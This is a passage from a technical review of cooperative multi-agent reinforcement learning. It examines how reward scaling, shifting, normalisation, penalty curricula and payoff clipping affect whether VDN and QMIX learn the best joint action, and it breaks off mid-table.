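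The results on the single-step games still hold, but they need another explanation. Perhaps nearly greedy exploration affects which of the many perfect fits training reaches. The stability of the end points doesn't settle whether it does. Until this is understood, a team trained without the constraint needs a direct check that its agents' highest-valued actions together maximise $Q_{tot}$, because zero training error doesn't guarantee it.

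## Does multiplying or shifting every reward change what the team learns?

The two hunters leave the animal alone when a joint catch earns 8 and a lone attack earns −12. A designer might multiply every reward by ten to make the prize stand out, or add 12 to every reward to remove the negative values. In theory, neither change affects the joint action that VDN or QMIX selects in this game. In practice, the size of the rewards can affect training. Adding a constant can also change the goal if the team's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts.

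### Multiplying every reward

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of rewards under a joint policy $\pi$. If the designer multiplies every reward by a constant $c$, the sum becomes

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c\,r_t\Big]=c\,J(\pi).$$

As long as $c$ is positive, a joint policy that beat another before the change still beats it afterwards, even when each agent sees only part of the state. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) prove this in *After Cooperation Is Learned*. They conclude that an agent's best response, meaning its best policy given what the others do, stays the same because the ranking of joint policies hasn't changed. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same too. With rewards of 80 and −120, the hunters' four zeros are still equilibria.

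The designer's goal therefore survives the change, but so does the learner's mistake. Let $w(\mathbf{u})$ be how often each joint action occurs in the data and $y(\mathbf{u})$ its reward. If both the rewards and the fitted values grow by a factor of $c$, the squared error becomes

$$\sum_{\mathbf{u}} w(\mathbf{u})\big(c\,Q_{tot}(\mathbf{u})-c\,y(\mathbf{u})\big)^2=c^2\sum_{\mathbf{u}} w(\mathbf{u})\big(Q_{tot}(\mathbf{u})-y(\mathbf{u})\big)^2 .$$

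Multiplying both the rewards and any fit to them by $c$ multiplies the error by $c^2$, so the best fit to the new rewards is the old best fit multiplied by $c$. With $c=10$, VDN's value for the joint catch goes from −6.22 to −62.2, and its value for staying away goes from −3.56 to −35.6. The same holds for QMIX, because a monotonic function multiplied by a positive constant is still monotonic. The errors of QMIX's two competing fits to this table rise from 320 and 288 to 32,000 and 28,800, and the fits are still separate local minima.

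In games with several steps, multiplying every reward and $Q_{tot}$ by $c$ also multiplies the target $r+\gamma\max Q_{tot}$ by $c$. Epsilon-greedy exploration stays the same because it depends only on which score is highest. An ideal learner whose starting scores were also $c$ times as large would take the same actions throughout training as in the original run.

Uniform rescaling therefore can't fix relative overgeneralisation. A hunter prefers Catch when $Rq>p(1-2q)$, where $q$ is the partner's attack rate, and multiplying $R$ and $p$ by the same constant leaves this condition unchanged. A change to the rewards matters only if it alters the ratio of $p$ to $R$, which is why non-linear changes such as clipping behave differently. Larger networks don't remove the obstacle either. When Wang and colleagues enlarged VDN and QMIX in tests on recorded StarCraft play, the extra parameters did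 not overcome the limits on what the two methods can represent.

### Exploration that depends on the size of the scores

Scale does matter under softmax exploration, in which an agent chooses action $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i(u)/T}$. The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. Multiplying every $Q_i(u)$ by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $T$ by $c$, so scaling up the rewards makes the agents greedier.

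When VDN is fitted to random play, it scores Catch 1.33 below the other two actions. At a temperature of 1, a hunter with these scores chooses Catch 12% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten widens the gap to 13.3, and the hunter then chooses Catch less than once in a million rounds. Dividing the original rewards by ten raises the rate to 30%.

Smaller rewards can rescue a team in this way when the penalty is mild. With $R=8$, $p=6$ and a temperature of 1, two hunters that have learned to stay away each attack about once in 790 rounds, and VDN scores fitted to that behaviour keep them there. If every reward is divided by ten, the only attack rate that can last is about 36%, and at that rate Catch has the highest score for both hunters. This doesn't work with $p=12$, because shrinking the rewards only moves the attack rate of such a pair closer to one in three, and Catch has the highest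 score only when the rate is above three in eight.

A designer could get the same result by raising the temperature from 1 to 10 and leaving the rewards alone, because the hunters' improvement comes from the extra exploration.

### Adding a constant

In a one-step game, adding a constant $b$ to every reward raises each row mean, each column mean and the grand mean by $b$, so VDN's value for every joint action also rises by $b$. QMIX can add the constant through the final bias of its mixing network, because Rashid and colleagues restrict only the weights to be non-negative. The highest-valued joint action stays the same in both cases.

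If the designer adds 12 to each of the hunters' rewards, a joint catch earns 20, a lone attack 0 and staying away 12. No reward is now negative, but VDN still values the joint catch at 5.78 and staying away at 8.44. The hunters avoid attacking because a lone attack earns 12 points less than staying away, and the shift doesn't change that difference.

A constant is also harmless when every episode lasts the same number of steps, $N$. Each joint policy then gains the same amount,

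$$b\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}),$$

and the ranking is unchanged. The learner does have a little more to learn, because the part of this amount still to come shrinks as the episode goes on, and the fitted values have to follow it.

The result no longer holds when the team's behaviour decides when the episode ends. Suppose a team can earn 5 points in 2 steps or 6 points in 10 steps, with no discounting:

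| | Original total | With −1 per step | With +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick plan: 5 points in 2 steps | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Slow plan: 6 points in 10 steps | 6 | −4 | 16 |

The slow plan is better under the original reward, but the quick plan is better with a penalty of 1 point per step. Any penalty above 1/8 of a point per step reverses the choice. A bonus per step can instead reward delay. With +1 per step, a team that wandered for 10 steps and earned no points would total 10, more than the quick plan's 7.

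The order reverses because rewards stop when the episode ends, so a team that finishes early avoids the later penalties. If the team lost 1 per step until step 10 under either plan, the quick plan would total −5 and the slow plan −4, which would restore the original order. Discounting makes the later penalties smaller, but their sum still depends on the length of the episode. A designer who cares about time may want a penalty per step, but the size of that penalty is then part of the goal.

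StarCraft battles vary in length in this way. Rashid and colleagues end an episode when either army is dead or when time runs out, and they count a timeout as a defeat. They offer a simple reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 0.05 per step to encourage faster wins. Without discounting, a win after 60 steps totals −2, and so does a defeat after 20 steps. A team that needs more than 60 steps to win would therefore get a higher total by losing within 20.

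### Why real training depends on the scale

The invariance under scaling assumes that the learner finds the best fit at every stage. The scores in a VDN table also scale exactly with the rewards if they start at zero and are trained by plain gradient descent. Deep networks depart from this exact scaling in several ways.

A network starts with random weights, so the size of its first scores does not depend on the rewards. If the rewards are tiny, those random scores determine for a long time which actions the agents favour. Larger rewards produce larger value targets and larger errors, which can cause bigger and less stable changes in the network's inner layers. Many programs therefore use gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set threshold. Clipping has more effect when rewards are large, because more gradients exceed the threshold.

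Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop also depart from exact scaling, because they divide each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate per update, whether the rewards are large or small. Rashid and colleagues trained QMIX with RMSprop and a learning rate of 0.0005. A single weight moving steadily at that rate needs 16,000 updates to go from 0 to 8, and 160,000 to reach 80. A network's output changes much faster because many weights move together, but it still has to change more when the rewards are larger.

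Larger rewards can also make the objective of predicting them increasingly dominate other training objectives that share layers of the same network.

### When a larger scale destroys cooperation

Hao and colleagues used this imbalance to test whether teams that already cooperate keep cooperating during further training. Their agents are actor-critic learners, in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates future reward. The two often share their lower layers, so training the critic also changes the features the actor uses.

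Hao and colleagues compared three versions of training, all starting from the same cooperative actor. In the shared-gradient version, the critic's errors adjusted the shared layers. The blocked-gradient version used the same critic but prevented its errors from adjusting those layers. The third version had no learned critic and used the rewards of whole episodes instead. They trained each version with rewards multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. They always tested the agents on the original rewards, so the scale could not affect the test itself. A run counted as failed after five failed checks in a row.

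The experiments used two small games for two agents. In MinEx, each agent is better at producing one of two goods and needs both. The pair does well over time if each agent specialises and shares, although either could gain immediately by not sharing. In CleanUp-lite, the agents collect apples by a river that they must also clean. Cleaning takes time away from harvesting, but without it the agents will have fewer apples to collect later.

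The MinEx runs used Adam with gradient clipping, and the CleanUp-lite runs used plain gradient descent without clipping. These are the numbers of failed runs:

| Reward scale | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinEx, shared gradients (60 runs each) | 2 | 1 | 30 | 56 | 60 |
| MinEx, blocked gradients (60 runs each) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MinEx, no critic (60 runs each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
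| CleanUp-lite, shared gradients (20 runs each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| CleanUp-lite, blocked gradients (20 runs each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CleanUp-lite, no critic (20 runs each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In MinEx, the failure rate with shared gradients rose from 3% at the smallest reward scale to 100% at the largest, although the scale changes neither the best responses nor the equilibria. Half of the runs failed even with the original rewards. In CleanUp-lite, the effect appeared only at scale 4. Hao and colleagues repeated that case from the original actor and four slightly altered copies, and 19 of 25 shared-gradient runs failed, compared with none in the other two versions. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one starting point, but the test did not include separately trained teams.

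Gradient measurements support this explanation. The actor's part of the update uses standardised estimates of how well each action did, which removes the reward scale, but the critic's part keeps it. In one training update that Hao and colleagues examined, the critic's gradient on the shared layers grew from 0.22 at scale 0.25 to 8.51 at scale 4, while the actor's stayed at about 0.15. Blocking the critic's gradient doesn't make the actor fully independent of the scale, because clipping applies to the whole network at once. In the same update, clipping left 36% of the actor's gradient at scale 0.25 and 1% at scale 4.

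The pattern changed when Hao and colleagues swapped the optimisers. With plain gradient descent and no clipping, none of 225 MinEx runs failed. With Adam and clipping, all 300 CleanUp-lite runs failed, at every scale and even without a critic. At scale 2, the shared-gradient CleanUp-lite runs lasted longest, about 60 of 200 updates on average, compared with 21 in the other versions. Because the swap changed the optimiser and the clipping together, we can't tell which of them mattered, but the results do show that shared gradients are neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation to collapse.

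The study's failure rates can't be used to estimate how often VDN or QMIX would fail. It tests actor-critic learners with separate incentives, whereas VDN and QMIX are value-decomposition methods for teams with one common reward. VDN and QMIX also have no separate actor for a critic to disturb, so this mechanism can't operate in them. In addition, the study's agents started out cooperating, while the hunters struggle to find cooperation in the first place. The findings that still apply are that two rewards with identical best policies can lead a neural network to different behaviour, and that the result can depend on the optimiser.

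### Reward scales in the common benchmarks

The default reward in the StarCraft challenge combines damage dealt, enemy units killed and a bonus for winning the battle. Designers can set each component separately, though Rashid and colleagues encourage everyone to use the defaults so that comparisons are fair. Unlike scaling every reward equally, changing one component alters its value relative to the others. For example, doubling the reward for damage but not the bonus for winning could change which joint policy is best.

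Reward sizes also differ widely between benchmarks. A perfect episode is worth 1 in a food-gathering task and 275 in the 25-round Climb Game, and a team that wins its StarCraft battles earns about 20. To use similar training settings across benchmarks, many programs standardise the rewards, usually by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks with EPyMARL, an open-source program they wrote for the purpose, in which reward standardisation is optional. For each of five families of tasks, they tried many combinations of settings on one task, with three runs per combination, and kept the one with the highest return. For both VDN and QMIX, the winning combination used standardisation in all five families.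 But the search varied the learning rate, network size and other settings at the same time, and they report only the winning combinations. The results suggest that value decomposition can perform well with standardisation, but don't measure how much standardisation contributes.

Their results do show that standardisation fails to cure miscoordination. One of the tasks is a penalty game of 25 rounds, with $k$ as the penalty:

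| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |

A perfect team earns 250 per episode, and a team that always plays the safe (b, b) earns 50. With $k=0$, VDN and QMIX reached 250. With $k$ at −25, −50, −75 or −100, both earned exactly 50. This switch is predicted by the average rewards under random play, which are $(10+k)/3$ for actions a and c and 2/3 for action b, so b has the highest average once $k$ falls below −8. Standardisation changes all these averages but not their order. The other seven algorithms also ended at about 50, so the problem extends beyond value decomposition.

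Standardisation didn't solve the problem of rare rewards either. Papoudakis and colleagues ran tests in a simulated warehouse where robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, VDN's best average return was 0.80 and QMIX's was 0.30. MAPPO, an actor-critic method, reached 49.42 without standardisation, although it had ten times as much training data.

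Measuring the effect of reward scale on VDN or QMIX requires training the same team repeatedly and changing only the scale. *Revisiting the Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) lists reward scaling among the programming details that can affect results, but its QMIX experiments concern other details, such as the optimiser and replay memory size. Replacing RMSprop with Adam raised QMIX's win rate on one very hard StarCraft map by 100 percentage points when eight games ran in parallel. When only one game ran at a time, Adam made the network prone to overfitting. Because the optimiser can have such a large effect, comparing papers that use different rewards and training settings can't isolate the effect of scale. The size of that effect on VDN and QMIX remains an open question.

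### What a running normaliser does

Standardising rewards with a fixed mean and standard deviation shifts them, then scales them by a positive factor. This preserves the goal in tasks of fixed length, but when length varies, subtracting a positive mean acts as a penalty per step, which can reverse the team's preferences just as the penalty of 1 did.

Suppose the team from the earlier example tries the quick and the slow plan equally often. It earns 11 points every 12 steps, a mean of 0.92 per step. Subtracting this mean from every reward gives the quick plan a total of 3.17 and the slow one −3.17, so the preference flips even though nobody meant to add a penalty per step. If the team always chose the slow plan, the mean would be 0.6 and the quick plan would still have the higher total, 3.8 against 0. Subtracting the mean favours the plan with more points per step, but the designer wanted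 more points per episode. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids this.

Programs usually don't know the mean and standard deviation in advance, so they update running estimates as the agents play. These estimates depend on what the agents do. When the hunters play at random, the mean reward is −4.44 and the standard deviation 7.17. Once both favour staying away and explore with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the mean is −0.76 and the standard deviation 2.96. If the normaliser follows current play, the same outcomes receive these rewards:

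| | Original reward | Standardised, random play | Standardised, staying away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint catch | 8 | 1.74 | 2.96 |
| Neither attacks | 0 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Lone attack | −12 | −1.05 | −3.79 |

Within each column, the rewards are in the correct order and, relative to staying away, a lone attack still loses 1.5 times as much as a joint catch gains. Mixing the columns causes the problem. If the program stores standardised rewards in its memory, a round in which neither hunter attacks is recorded as 0.62 in early play and 0.26 in later play. If the hunters tried Left mainly at the start and Right mainly later, the stored data would favour Left, although the two actions are equally good.

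Storing the original rewards and standardising them again for each batch solves that problem, but games with several steps have another. The training target includes an estimate of future reward from an older copy of the network, which was trained on rewards standardised with earlier statistics. When the standard deviation falls from 7.17 to 2.96, current rewards become 2.4 times as large relative to those older estimates. Until the estimates adjust to the new scale, training gives too much weight to immediate rewards.

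The team therefore has no fixed objective while the statistics are changing. Once they stabilise, the normaliser again applies a fixed shift and scaling, but by then the agents may have learned a habit such as staying away. Dividing every reward by one constant chosen before training avoids both the changing objective and the hidden penalty per step.

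## Does easing the penalty for failed coordination help?

Lowering only the miscoordination penalty changes the ratio of penalty to prize, whereas rescaling every reward does not. If the designer lowers the penalty early in training and then restores it in full, the team may keep attacking together under the original reward. Researchers call such a progression from easier to harder tasks a curriculum.

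### Why the habit can survive the full penalty

Keep the prize at 8 and let the penalty $p$ vary. Under random play, VDN's score for Catch exceeds its score for Left by the difference between the two row averages:

$$\frac{8-2p}{3}-\frac{-p}{3}=\frac{8-p}{3}.$$

Catch therefore has the highest score once $p$ is below 8. With no penalty, VDN values a joint catch at 4.44, a lone attack at 1.78 and staying away at −0.89. These values are still wrong, but the best joint action now has the highest value. QMIX can reproduce the penalty-free table exactly, because Catch is never worse than the other actions, whatever the partner does.

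Catch's advantage over Left is $Rq-p(1-2q)$, where $q$ is the partner's attack rate and $p$ is the penalty. With $p$ restored to 12, Catch is better only when $q$ is above 0.375, and random play gives a $q$ slightly below that.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work through the same kind of game with a prize of 3 and a penalty of 6, where the threshold is 2/5. Hunters who have already learned to attack together are far above 0.375:

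| Behaviour in the data | Partner's attack rate | Catch minus Left, $p=0$ | Catch minus Left, $p=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour Left, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.033 | 0.27 | −10.93 |
| Random play | 0.333 | 2.67 | −1.33 |
| Both favour Catch, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.933 | 7.47 | 17.87 |

Without a penalty, Catch is the better action even when both hunters have learned to stay away, so removing the penalty can help a team that is already stuck. In the bottom row, restoring the penalty makes Catch more attractive, because a hunter who hangs back leaves its partner to attack alone, which triggers the penalty. The penalty discourages attacking when the partner attacks less than half the time and encourages it when the partner attacks more than half the time.

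Exploration has to stay moderate when the penalty returns. If both hunters favour Catch, each attacks with probability $1-2\varepsilon/3$, which is above 0.375 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.94. Restarting exploration from fully random play would push this probability back to one in three, and the new data would again favour staying away. If a catch takes three hunters with six actions each, with the same payoffs, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls to about 0.68.

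### CURO: train, transfer, restore

CURO ("curriculum learning for relative overgeneralisation", 2022 to 2024) turns this idea into a training procedure. The designer first makes one or more easier versions of the task by scaling down the penalty in the reward. The team trains on the easiest version first and works up to the task with the original reward. For each new version, the team starts from the value function it has already learned. If the learning algorithm can reuse old data, as QMIX can, the team also keeps its replay buffer, which stores past play.

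The curriculum can be very short. In both the predator-prey and StarCraft experiments, CURO used a single easier task with no penalty and then went straight to the full task. It didn't restart exploration at the switch, so $\varepsilon$ kept falling on its original schedule, from 1 to 0.05 over 400,000 steps. In the robot experiments, an easier stage ended when performance was close to levelling off. The two-hunter calculation suggests a more direct test of when to move on, based on whether each agent's partners cooperate often enough for cooperation to survive the next penalty.

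In the first predator-prey task, eight predators earn 10 for a capture and lose 2 for a failed attempt. The second has 16 predators, and each capture needs three of them. The StarCraft experiments used four maps. Gupta and colleagues point out that the benchmark's default reward does not penalise losing one's own units, a choice made with QMIX in mind. CURO's developers added such a penalty, weighting friendly and enemy lives equally. QMIX and QPLEX then learned nothing useful on any of the four maps, while Weighted QMIX won every battle on one map and failed on the other three. QMIX with CURO won nearly every battle on all four, and the comparison included its training steps on the easier task.

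Restoring the penalty also changed how the teams fought. The CURO teams took less damage overall than teams trained with QMIX on the default reward, and they still won nearly all their battles. A designer who cares about casualties would therefore get a worse result from the easier reward, even though it produces wins.

The robot experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with several agents each controlling part of one robot's body. The developers multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100 and used the ordinary penalty for the easier stage. They applied CURO to HAPPO and HATRPO, which adjust the agents' policies directly. On the robot with the hundredfold penalty, HATRPO also trained at an intermediate stage with a thirtyfold penalty. HATRPO improved by a large margin on all four robots. HAPPO, which had suffered less from the penalty, improved on most of them and got neither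 better nor worse on one.

### Why the stored play matters

When CURO transferred the value function without the old replay buffer, QMIX did worse on both predator-prey tasks and its results were less stable on two StarCraft maps.

The two-hunter game suggests why. The fit depends on how often the partner attacked in the stored data, which can differ from how often it attacks now. Suppose that, after the penalty returns, both hunters go back to favouring Left with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Fitted only to their new play, VDN scores Catch 10.9 below Left. If half the stored data still comes from when both favoured Catch, the best fit to all the data scores Catch 3.7 above Left. The old rounds can therefore lead the hunters back to Catch before they settle on Left.

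This calculation uses full-penalty rewards for the old rounds. If the program kept the rewards from the penalty-free stage, its memory would contain old lone attacks scored 0 and new ones scored −12, and it would train on a mixture of two tasks until the old data was gone. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) describes a simple solution from single-robot learning. Its curriculum first rewards only the task and later adds terms for how the robot behaves. The program stores both rewards with every step, so it can reuse the early data under the full reward.

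For a single agent, though, the memory may matter much less. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) tested a similar two-stage method and found that its success came mainly from the network weights learned in the first stage. Emptying the replay buffer at the switch changed little. One plausible reason is that a single agent has no partner whose past cooperation needs to stay in the data. But the two studies also used different algorithms and tasks, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

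### Learning many penalties at once

Gupta and colleagues' method, UneVEn, trains on related rewards at the same time instead of one after another. Each reward is a weighted sum of events, $r=\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}$. In the two-hunter game, $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ would record whether a joint catch or a lone attack occurred, and $\mathbf{w}$ would be $(8,-12)$. The agents learn to predict the discounted future totals of these events, known as successor features. Multiplying these totals by a different $\mathbf{w}$ gives the value of the same behaviour under a different penalty, without further training.

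At the start of each episode, the program draws several weight vectors at random near the original one, some describing easier tasks and some harder ones. Early in training, the agents choose their actions according to these related tasks 70% of the time, and this share gradually falls to zero. All the resulting data also trains the scores for the original reward. The more successful variant picks the task with the highest current estimated value, which favours easier tasks that the team has already solved.

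A little of this help may be enough for the original task. Suppose the hunters play at random, except that in some rounds they follow the solution to an easier version and both attack. With a penalty of 12, the game is so close to the boundary that VDN's best fit favours Catch once more than one round in 28 is of this kind.

On the grid where three predators must capture together, UneVEn solved the task at every penalty tested, including those from 0.008 upwards, where VDN and QMIX both failed. When Gupta and colleagues had the agents learn the related tasks but always act on the original one, the method failed at penalties of 0.012 and 0.016. The benefit therefore came from the joint captures that acting on the easier tasks added to the data. Choosing related tasks uniformly at random gave less reliable results at 0.016, because the agents sometimes acted on a task harder than the original.

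UneVEn requires specifying in advance which events earn rewards and how much each is worth, although other work suggests that agents can learn both. The number of predictions it makes also grows with the number of events. The full method relies on VDN's sum of the agents' individual values and can't be applied directly to QMIX.

### Trying random rewards

A designer who doesn't know which change to the reward would help can try many. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, train separate teams on randomly altered rewards, test every team on the original reward, and continue training the best one on that reward. They call the method reward-randomised policy gradient, or RPG.

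Their starting point is the stag hunt, in which each hunter receives its own payoff. Two hunters who both pursue the stag get 4 each, and two who both settle for a hare get 1 each. If they split, the one with the hare gets 3 and the one left with the stag gets $c$, a large loss. A hunter gains from choosing the stag only if its partner does so with a probability above

$$\frac{1-c}{2-c},$$

which is 0.857 for $c=-5$ and 0.990 for $c=-100$. If both hunters start below the threshold, each learns to choose the stag less often. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly, the chance that at least one starts above it is 26.5% for $c=-5$ and 2.0% for $c=-100$. This is the upper limit that Tang and colleagues prove for ordinary policy-gradient learning. Even ten restarts at $c=-100$ would succeed at most 18% of the time.

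Random payoffs remove the dependence on $c$. Suppose all four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In a quarter of draws, the stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so both hunters learn to pursue it. In another quarter, each hunter does best by matching the other, and by symmetry half of those runs end with both on the stag. The chance of cooperation is therefore 3/8 per draw, and the chance that at least one of ten teams finds the cooperative outcome is 99.1%. The theorem in the paper gives 99.4% because it uses 0.4 per draw, which the direct count doesn't support, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion.

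Monster-Hunt, one of the larger games used to test RPG, resembles the two-hunter game with a safe distraction added. Two agents move on a 5 × 5 grid. Each gets 5 if they catch a monster together, loses 2 for meeting it alone and gets 2 for eating an apple. One useful altered reward kept the 5 for a joint catch but removed the penalty and the apple reward. Under some of the altered rewards, the agents learned to meet on one square and wait for the monster. With further training on the original reward, they improved on this by learning to meet first and then chase the monster together. RPG did better than six other methods, including one that gave both agents the same reward.

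The last stage also mattered in Agar.io, a game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, the best team trained on altered rewards scored 6.0 under the original reward, and further training raised its score to 8.9. Training several teams without altering the rewards reached only 3.3. Some altered rewards produced odd behaviour. When the agents shared all rewards, the smaller one learned to wait in a corner for its partner to eat it. A different team went on to the last stage because teams were selected by their score under the original reward.

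These results come from three runs per experiment with policy-gradient learners that received individual rewards, so they don't show how well random rewards would work with VDN or QMIX. In actor-critic methods, the critic still predicts the altered reward after the switch, so Tang and colleagues train the critic alone for a while before letting the policy change. This makes the last stage much more stable.

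### What restoring the reward guarantees

A temporary change to the reward can't alter which joint policy is best at the end, because the final stage of training uses the original reward. This holds for any task, including those with hidden information or episodes of varying length. The learner may still fail to find that policy, so the final test must use the original reward. A team tested under the reduced penalty could score well while making many mistakes that the original reward penalises heavily.

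How useful the easier stage is depends on what it teaches. Let $A(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of joint policy $\pi$ without the penalty, and $B(\pi)$ its expected discounted number of failed attempts. The total is

$$J_p(\pi)=A(\pi)-p\,B(\pi).$$

If the best policy under a low penalty makes no failed attempts, it remains the best under every higher penalty, since raising $p$ can't lower its return or raise any other policy's. The joint catch in the two-hunter game is an example. If the best policy under the low penalty does make failed attempts, a different policy may be best under a higher one.

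Larger predator-prey games have this problem. Gupta and colleagues point out that, with no penalty, predators next to a prey do best to attempt a capture whether or not enough partners join in. They therefore learn in the easier task to attack without checking for partners. Suppose a hunter attacks whenever it reaches the animal, and its partner is there half the time. With the full penalty, an attack averages $(8-12)/2=-2$. The hunter should learn to wait for its partner, but if it responds to the average, it will stop attacking.

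Gupta and colleagues trained teams with a penalty of 0.004 and tested them, without further training, at 0.2 and 0.5. Teams trained with VDN or either of two other methods did badly because they hadn't learned to avoid failed captures. The UneVEn teams coped because they could combine their predictions with the new penalty.

*ColorGrid* (2025) shows both the benefit of restoring a penalty gradually and how the skill can disappear. Two agents collect coloured blocks and share a reward of +1 for the current goal colour and −1 for either of the others. The penalty rose from zero to its full value between 4 million and 10 million steps of an 80-million-step run. These are the average final rewards over three runs:

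| | Penalty raised gradually | Full penalty throughout |
|---|---|---|
| With extra training to predict the goal colour | 48.8 | −0.7 |
| Without it | 32.8 | −1.0 |

With half as many blocks on the grid, agents without the extra training stopped collecting as soon as the penalty began to rise, while those with it recovered. In another version, one agent had to infer the goal colour from the other's movements. It explored while there was no penalty, then stopped collecting when the penalty returned, presumably because it had learned to pick up blocks but not to tell which ones were worth collecting. *ColorGrid* trains each agent separately with a policy-gradient method and penalises choosing the wrong block, so it tests the curriculum rather than value decomposition.

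Raising the penalty in smaller steps gives the learner more chances to adjust. Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes*, study this for single robots that must switch between two routes separated by heavily penalised states. Small changes to the robot's policy lead it into these states, and the penalty pushes it back towards the old route. Cao and colleagues remove the penalty, train the robot, and then restore the penalty in one or more steps. They prove that each step improves the policy as measured by the final reward. The formula for $J_p$ similarly implies that no step makes a team's policy worse, provided the learner finds the best policy at every step. Cao and colleagues can't guarantee that the learner will find it when the penalty simply grows.

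In a simulated moon landing, the curriculum took about 38,000 steps to switch the agent from the right-hand route to the left, while learning from scratch took 163,000. Ordinary further training hadn't produced the switch after 300,000 steps. But in a navigation task with a very small barrier, the curriculum took 117,000 steps and learning from scratch only 55,000. Removing the penalty and then restoring it can slow learning down if the penalty wasn't what kept the agent from learning.

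A team can also lose cooperation after it has learned to work under the full penalty. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discovering cooperation from keeping it. In its stag hunt, a hunter gets 5 for a joint success, 2 for a hare and −5 for pursuing the stag alone, so pursuing the stag is better on average only if its partner cooperates more than 70% of the time. Below that rate, ordinary learning pushes the hunter towards the hare. The threshold approaches 100% as the loss grows, whereas in the two-hunter game it never exceeds 50%, because a hunter who hangs back shares the penalty for its partner's lone attack. A curriculum should therefore have more room for error with one team reward than with separate payoffs.

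Ganguly and colleagues propose to protect cooperation by weakening updates that follow an uncertain partner's actions, but their evidence is inconsistent. The setting that weakens these updates did better in the main experiment. In a further test with heavy partner noise, however, it reduced cooperation to about 50%, while cooperation under ordinary learning stayed above 90%.

### When there is no penalty to lower

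CURO needs an explicit penalty for miscoordination, and its developers name this requirement as its main limitation. Wei and Luke's game has no negative rewards to remove, so the designer would have to change the positive rewards instead.

Several later methods leave the reward alone and change the learner. Zhu and colleagues train each agent separately and have it predict a range of possible next states. The agent then learns from the best of these, as if its partners had done their part. Their analysis assumes that the same joint action always has the same result. Where chance plays a role, the best predicted state may reflect luck rather than good teamwork. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) builds links between different agents' actions into the policy. This method kept working in a game with a penalty for failed coordination, while the success of all the methods it was compared with fell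 sharply. Without the links, it failed too. Tao and colleagues' value-decomposition method learned to capture prey under penalties of up to 5.

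## Can the payoffs be transformed so that the best joint action becomes learnable?

A curriculum lowers the penalty and later restores it. A designer could instead change the payoffs permanently, so that VDN or QMIX learns the joint catch without separate stages. The change must be goal-preserving, meaning that the best joint policy under the original reward is still the best under the new one. It must also make the best joint action learnable, meaning that the learner's closest fit to the new payoffs ranks that action first. Uniform rescaling preserves the goal but leaves the joint catch as hard to learn as before.

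Wan and colleagues define learnability more precisely, as the condition that the agents' individual best actions form the joint action with the highest true value. They split this condition into IGM and True-Global-Max (TGM). TGM requires the learned team value to peak at the same joint action as the true value. VDN and QMIX satisfy IGM by construction, so the hunters' problem is a failure of TGM.

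### Clipping the hunters' penalties

Replacing every negative reward with 0 turns the two-hunter game into the curriculum's penalty-free game, where both VDN and QMIX can learn to attack.

Dividing the negative rewards by ten also works under random play. The penalty for a lone attack is now 1.2, and VDN's estimated values are 3.38 for a joint catch, 1.11 for a lone attack and −1.16 for staying away. For QMIX, the best fit that ranks Catch first has a squared error of 2.9, compared with 68.6 for the best fit that ranks it last. But this milder change doesn't help a team that has already learned to stay away, because VDN ranks Catch first only if the partner attacks more than 11.5% of the time, and a partner that favours Left with $\varepsilon=0.1$ attacks 3.3% of the time.

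Both changes preserve the best joint action in a one-step game with deterministic payoffs, because they never reverse the order of two rewards. For clipping, the best reward must also be positive. In the repair example every outcome has a negative reward, so clipping would set the whole table to zero.

The best joint action may remain unlearnable even when clipping the rewards keeps it the best. In the Climb Game, clipping the two −30s to 0 leaves 11 as the largest reward. Under random play, Agent 1's actions a and c then tie for the highest average reward at 3.67, while Agent 2's best action is b, which averages 4.33. VDN's fit therefore leads the agents to choose either (c, b), which is worth 6, or (a, b), which had a reward of −30 before clipping.

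### Chance and time

Clipping can also change the goal itself once rewards depend on chance or arrive over several steps. Suppose one joint action pays +10 or −12 at even odds and another always pays +1. The gamble loses 1 on average, so the sure reward is better. After clipping, the gamble pays +10 or 0 and averages 5. A sequence of rewards needs no chance to produce the same reversal:

| | Original | Negatives clipped to 0 | Negatives divided by ten |
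|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −12 at even odds (average) | −1 | 5 | 4.4 |
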